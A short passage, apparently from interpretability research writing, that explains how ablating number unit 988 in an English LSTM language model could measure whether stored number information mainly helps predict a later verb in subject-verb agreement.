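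Researchers could also calculate Q for the number units in the existing English LSTM without retraining it. They would set unit 988 to zero at the second "the" in "The boy near the cars greets", restore its normal value after the verb, and compare the change in the prediction of "cars" with the change in the prediction of "greets". A high Q would show that the stored number information mainly helps predict the later word at that point, but only the training experiments could show that the model learned to store it because of losses on later words.
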